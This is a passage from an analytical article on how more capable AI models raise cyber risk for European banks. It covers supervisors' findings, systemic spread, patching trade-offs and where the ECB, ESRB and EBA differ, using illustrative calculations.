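| Frontier model for all | €1,000,000 |
| Frontier model for the 500 most important, cheap model for the rest | €97,500 |
| Cheap model for all | €50,000 |

The mixed approach costs about a tenth as much as using the frontier model throughout. It is based on the study's observation that cheaper models suit high-volume work and tasks that do not need the most advanced abilities.

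Some of the disadvantage would remain. A bank may have legal or security reasons not to use a Chinese model, which a criminal won't have. Most importantly, a criminal only has to get a flaw to work, while the bank has to repair it, and testing and waiting make that slow. The ECB's conclusion is probably right for the next few years, but more because repair is slow than because good models are expensive. If so, cheaper access to frontier models would help banks less than hiring more engineers and approving changes faster.

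### From one break-in to the whole system

According to the study, an attack can spread through interrupted operations, financial links and lost confidence, and it can begin outside banking. Suppose criminals shut down a company that checks customers' identities for eight banks. None of the eight can then open accounts or approve new devices, which is an operational interruption. If one of them then fails to send a payment that another bank was counting on, the trouble has spread through a financial link. If customers of a ninth bank, which does not use the company, see the news and move their savings, the trouble has spread through lost confidence.

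Most attacks will not get that far, because several things have to go wrong in turn. With invented probabilities:

| What has to happen | Chance, given the previous step |
|---|---|
| Criminals break into an important shared supplier in a given year | 20% |
| The disruption lasts more than a day | 25% |
| It stops a service for which banks have no substitute | 40% |
| Customers at other banks lose confidence | 10% |

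Multiplying these gives 0.2% a year, or once in 500 years. If AI doubles the first number, the total doubles to 0.4%. AI attackers mainly affect the first step, and banks and supervisors can influence the other three. Halving the chance that the disruption lasts more than a day, for instance by rehearsing recovery better, would cancel the increase. The calculation would understate the risk if criminals used AI to attack several suppliers at once, or to spread false rumours about healthy banks during an outage.

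Vujčić spoke on 16 November at the opening of Euro Finance Week in Frankfurt. He said that AI models' rapidly improving cyber abilities and the concentration of critical technology suppliers both pose systemic risks, according to trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026). Two days later, the ECB described these suppliers as a limited number of American companies.

### Weaknesses at 92% of banks

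The ECB's latest annual supervisory review found weaknesses in cyber and ICT risk at 92% of banks and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, Walker reported on 20 November. The review covers only the large euro-area banks that the ECB supervises directly, although the headline on Walker's article refers to EU banks.

A weakness is a shortcoming that supervisors have found in how a bank manages the risk, whether or not a criminal could exploit it. One bank might have an outdated list of its software, while another has left a payment server open to the internet without a critical patch. ECB inspectors grade their findings from low to very high severity, but both banks would count equally in a figure for banks with any weakness.

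Such a figure will also almost always be high if supervisors check enough areas. If they examine 20 areas and a typical bank has a 12% chance of falling short in each, independently of the others, the chance of at least one weakness is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or about 92%. Yet the bank would be sound in 17 to 18 of the 20 areas on average. The 92% could therefore describe an industry that does most things properly or one in which most banks have serious problems.

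The scores are more informative because they involve a judgement about how bad the problems are. The ECB scores banks from 1 to 4, where 1 is best. Forvis Mazars' *ECB supervisory priorities 2026-2028* describes 3 and 4 as the weakest categories, so a poor score presumably means one of those. Supervisors consider both how much risk a bank faces and how well it controls that risk, so a large bank with hundreds of old systems can score worse than a simple one with equally good security staff. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to the danger, but it is less reliable for judging the competence of the people managing it.

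In the 2025 review, only about a quarter of banks had an overall score of 3 or 4, and the average was 2.5, the best since 2016. The overall score also covers a bank's business model, governance, credit risk and liquidity, so good results elsewhere can offset a bad one for technology. An overall score of 2 therefore doesn't show whether a bank's systems are safe. In 2025, the ECB had already named operational and ICT risk as one of four areas of weakness. Its *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025) nevertheless found that banks continued to have strong capital and liquidity.

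Better supervision may explain some of the bad results. In February the EBA (2026) followed up an earlier examination of how national supervisors and the ECB assess ICT risk. It found notable progress, driven largely by DORA, but also found that making supervision consistent across the EU would take further work and investment. Supervisors who look harder will find more weaknesses, so a bank's score could get worse even as its security improved. None of the weaknesses shows that AI caused an attack. Most are probably older than the models, but they matter more now because attackers can find and use them faster.

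The review did not lead to a general increase in capital requirements, which the ECB (2026) kept broadly stable for 2027. For 2026, requirements and guidance had totalled 15.6% of risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets, weighted by risk). The ECB can order a bank to repair a vulnerable server by a certain date without changing its capital requirement. Such an order deals with the problem directly, while extra capital would not patch the server.

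### Priorities for 2027 to 2029

In announcing its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), the ECB said it would focus on banks' financial and operational resilience. Operational resilience is a bank's ability to keep its services running during a disruption and restore them afterwards, whether the cause is a cyberattack, a failure at a provider or a fault in the bank's own AI systems.

A&O Shearman's *ECB SREP review findings and supervisory priorities for 2026–2028* shows that operational resilience and sound ICT were already one of two main priorities in the previous round. Supervisors were to concentrate there on DORA's rules for managing technology suppliers and responding to incidents. The ECB treated banks' AI strategies, governance and risk management as a medium- to longer-term matter. The events of 2026 have made that order of priorities harder to defend, since nearly nine in ten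 significant banks already use generative AI.

Significant banks must return the ECB's IT risk questionnaire in February 2027. Under DORA's three-year cycle, banks selected for threat-led testing should normally be tested at least once by the end of 2029. If the timing were random, about a third of them would not be tested until 2029. The ECB could reduce the danger from this delay by testing the banks with the worst scores first.

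Attackers' tools change so quickly that a three-year plan built around what models could do in November 2026 would soon be out of date. If cheap models keep catching up on routine tasks every four months, they will do so nine times before the end of 2029. Targets that do not depend on any particular model, such as the number of hours a bank needs to restore payments from clean backups, should last longer.

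### The call for "quick and dirty" answers

On 3 December Clancy reported a warning to European regulators that financial firms face an AI cyber crisis. The story includes calls for the authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Risk.net lists the story under the ESRB, the ECB, Italy's central bank and the Dutch bank Rabobank.

A quick and dirty answer can start soon but leaves much of the problem unsolved. For example, a supervisor might tell banks to disconnect any old system they cannot patch within a week, even though some services would become slower. Replacing the old systems would be more thorough.

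The case for speed can be put in numbers. Say a rough measure takes one month to introduce and removes half the risk, while a thorough one takes 18 months and removes 90%. Counting one unit for each month at full risk:

| | Risk over two years | Risk over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Rough measure only | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| Thorough measure only | 18.6 | 21 |
| Rough measure first, then the thorough one | 10.1 | 12.5 |

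For a little over three years, the rough measure alone does better than the thorough one alone, and doing both is best. But the rough measure could reduce the pressure to adopt the thorough one, so that it never arrives. The temporary rule would need an end date from the start.

The complaint about technology companies is also well founded. If a supplier takes 45 days to write a patch after learning of a flaw, and a bank then takes 12 days to install it, the whole process takes 57 days. Halving the bank's time would save six days, while halving the supplier's would save more than 22 for every customer. DORA gives the authorities limited power to make suppliers act, because they cannot fine a critical provider for rejecting a recommendation.

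"Poor" patching can mean slow patching or patches that break things. A supplier that responds to criticism of slow patches by testing less will soon release faulty ones.

### The November outages and the cost of haste

The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, described a week of outages that led many people to suspect an attack. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft also said that AI did not cause its outage.

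Coincidences like this are more common than they seem. If an average of two outages a week make the news, and they happen independently, there will be a week with five or more between two and three times a year on average.

AI may still have played an indirect part. Organisations are rushing to patch flaws that AI has found, and rushed patches can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. That is one official's explanation of one outage, but it is a real example of the danger the ESRB warned about in July, that banks might have to choose between staying exposed and testing less.

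Which of the two a bank should choose depends on the flaw. In this example, an outage costs the bank €5 million and a break-in €50 million. An untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and ten days of testing cut that to 0.5%. The bank can also install the patch on 5% of its machines for a day and continue only if nothing goes wrong. (The example assumes that this trial reveals every fault.)

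| Expected cost | Flaw attackers are likely to use: 0.1% chance of a break-in per day | Obscure flaw: 0.01% per day |
|---|---|---|
| Install everywhere at once | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Test for ten days, then install | €525,000 | €75,000 |
| Trial on 5% of machines for a day | €55,000 | €10,000 |

Careful testing is by far the worst choice for the first flaw, but better than haste for the obscure one. The trial works better than either, which suggests that banks could avoid much of the dilemma by preparing their systems to take patches in stages. This is easy with 10,000 office computers but hard with a single central ledger, which a bank cannot update for only 5% of its customers. Old systems are therefore a problem even when a patch exists.

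Changing encryption is a much larger job than installing a patch. In the spring, Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) had said that AI and quantum computing might force a partial rethink of cyber security. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer US post-quantum standards were unaffected. Banks use cryptography to protect payments and logins, so they now have a stronger reason to list where they use older methods and to replace them sooner, but not without testing the replacements.

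### Where the authorities agree and differ

The ECB, the ESRB and the EBA all think that more capable AI models increase cyber risk and that banks depend on too few technology providers. The ECB and the EBA also consider banks financially strong. In the foreword to its November review, the ECB described them as "strongly positioned to absorb shocks".

| | How urgent | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
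| ECB | attackers could have the advantage in the near term | fix known weaknesses, patch faster, prepare fallbacks, more computing power in Europe |
| ESRB | a systemic risk that no existing framework fully contains | a coordinated EU response, wider access to models, protection of payment systems |
| EBA | banks are resilient, but threats call for continued vigilance | faster detection, containment and recovery, threat-led tests, more sharing of information |

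The EBA's tone is the calmest, partly because "continued vigilance" had to cover government debt and geopolitics as well as cyberattacks, but its practical advice is more direct. According to EconoTimes' account of Lagarde's remarks, the November report recommends that banks detect and contain attacks faster and improve their ability to respond and recover.

Lagarde sounded much more alarmed. At the Frankfurt European Banking Congress on 20 November, she called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance. The overview of the ECB's own review, however, opens with a heading that mentions risks from AI valuations, government finances and geoeconomic tensions, but not cyber threats. The emphasis may differ because an attack could stop payments tomorrow, while a fall in AI shares or a debt crisis might do more damage over several years. Central Banking's *AI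 may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported a similarly broad concern from ECB official Cornelia Holthausen, who said rapid advances in technology pose multiple risks to financial stability.

The authorities differ more clearly on the rules. The ESRB concluded in July that no fully effective framework yet exists. When the EBA and its two sister agencies endorsed the ESRB's warning, they called DORA and the EU's AI Act a strong regulatory foundation, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models*. Both views can be true. DORA can require a bank to have enough security staff, but those people still have to be trained, and it does not bind the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The three agencies therefore wanted these maintainers involved, as well as AI companies, software suppliers and security firms.

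The ESRB also puts more weight on coordination, because no single bank can deal with a flaw that all banks share. It called for a response that includes national authorities, financial institutions and critical technology providers, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026). It also wanted public and private operators of payment and settlement systems to review their security thoroughly, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. That includes the ECB and the national central banks, which run T2, the system that failed for ten hours in February 2025.

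The remedies also differ in how long they take. A bank can rehearse its recovery plan next month. The ECB estimates that raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030 would require investing roughly €1.3 trillion. That might reduce Europe's dependence on foreign companies in the 2030s, but in their study for the ECB, Wendelborn and his co-authors expect attackers to have their advantage well before then.
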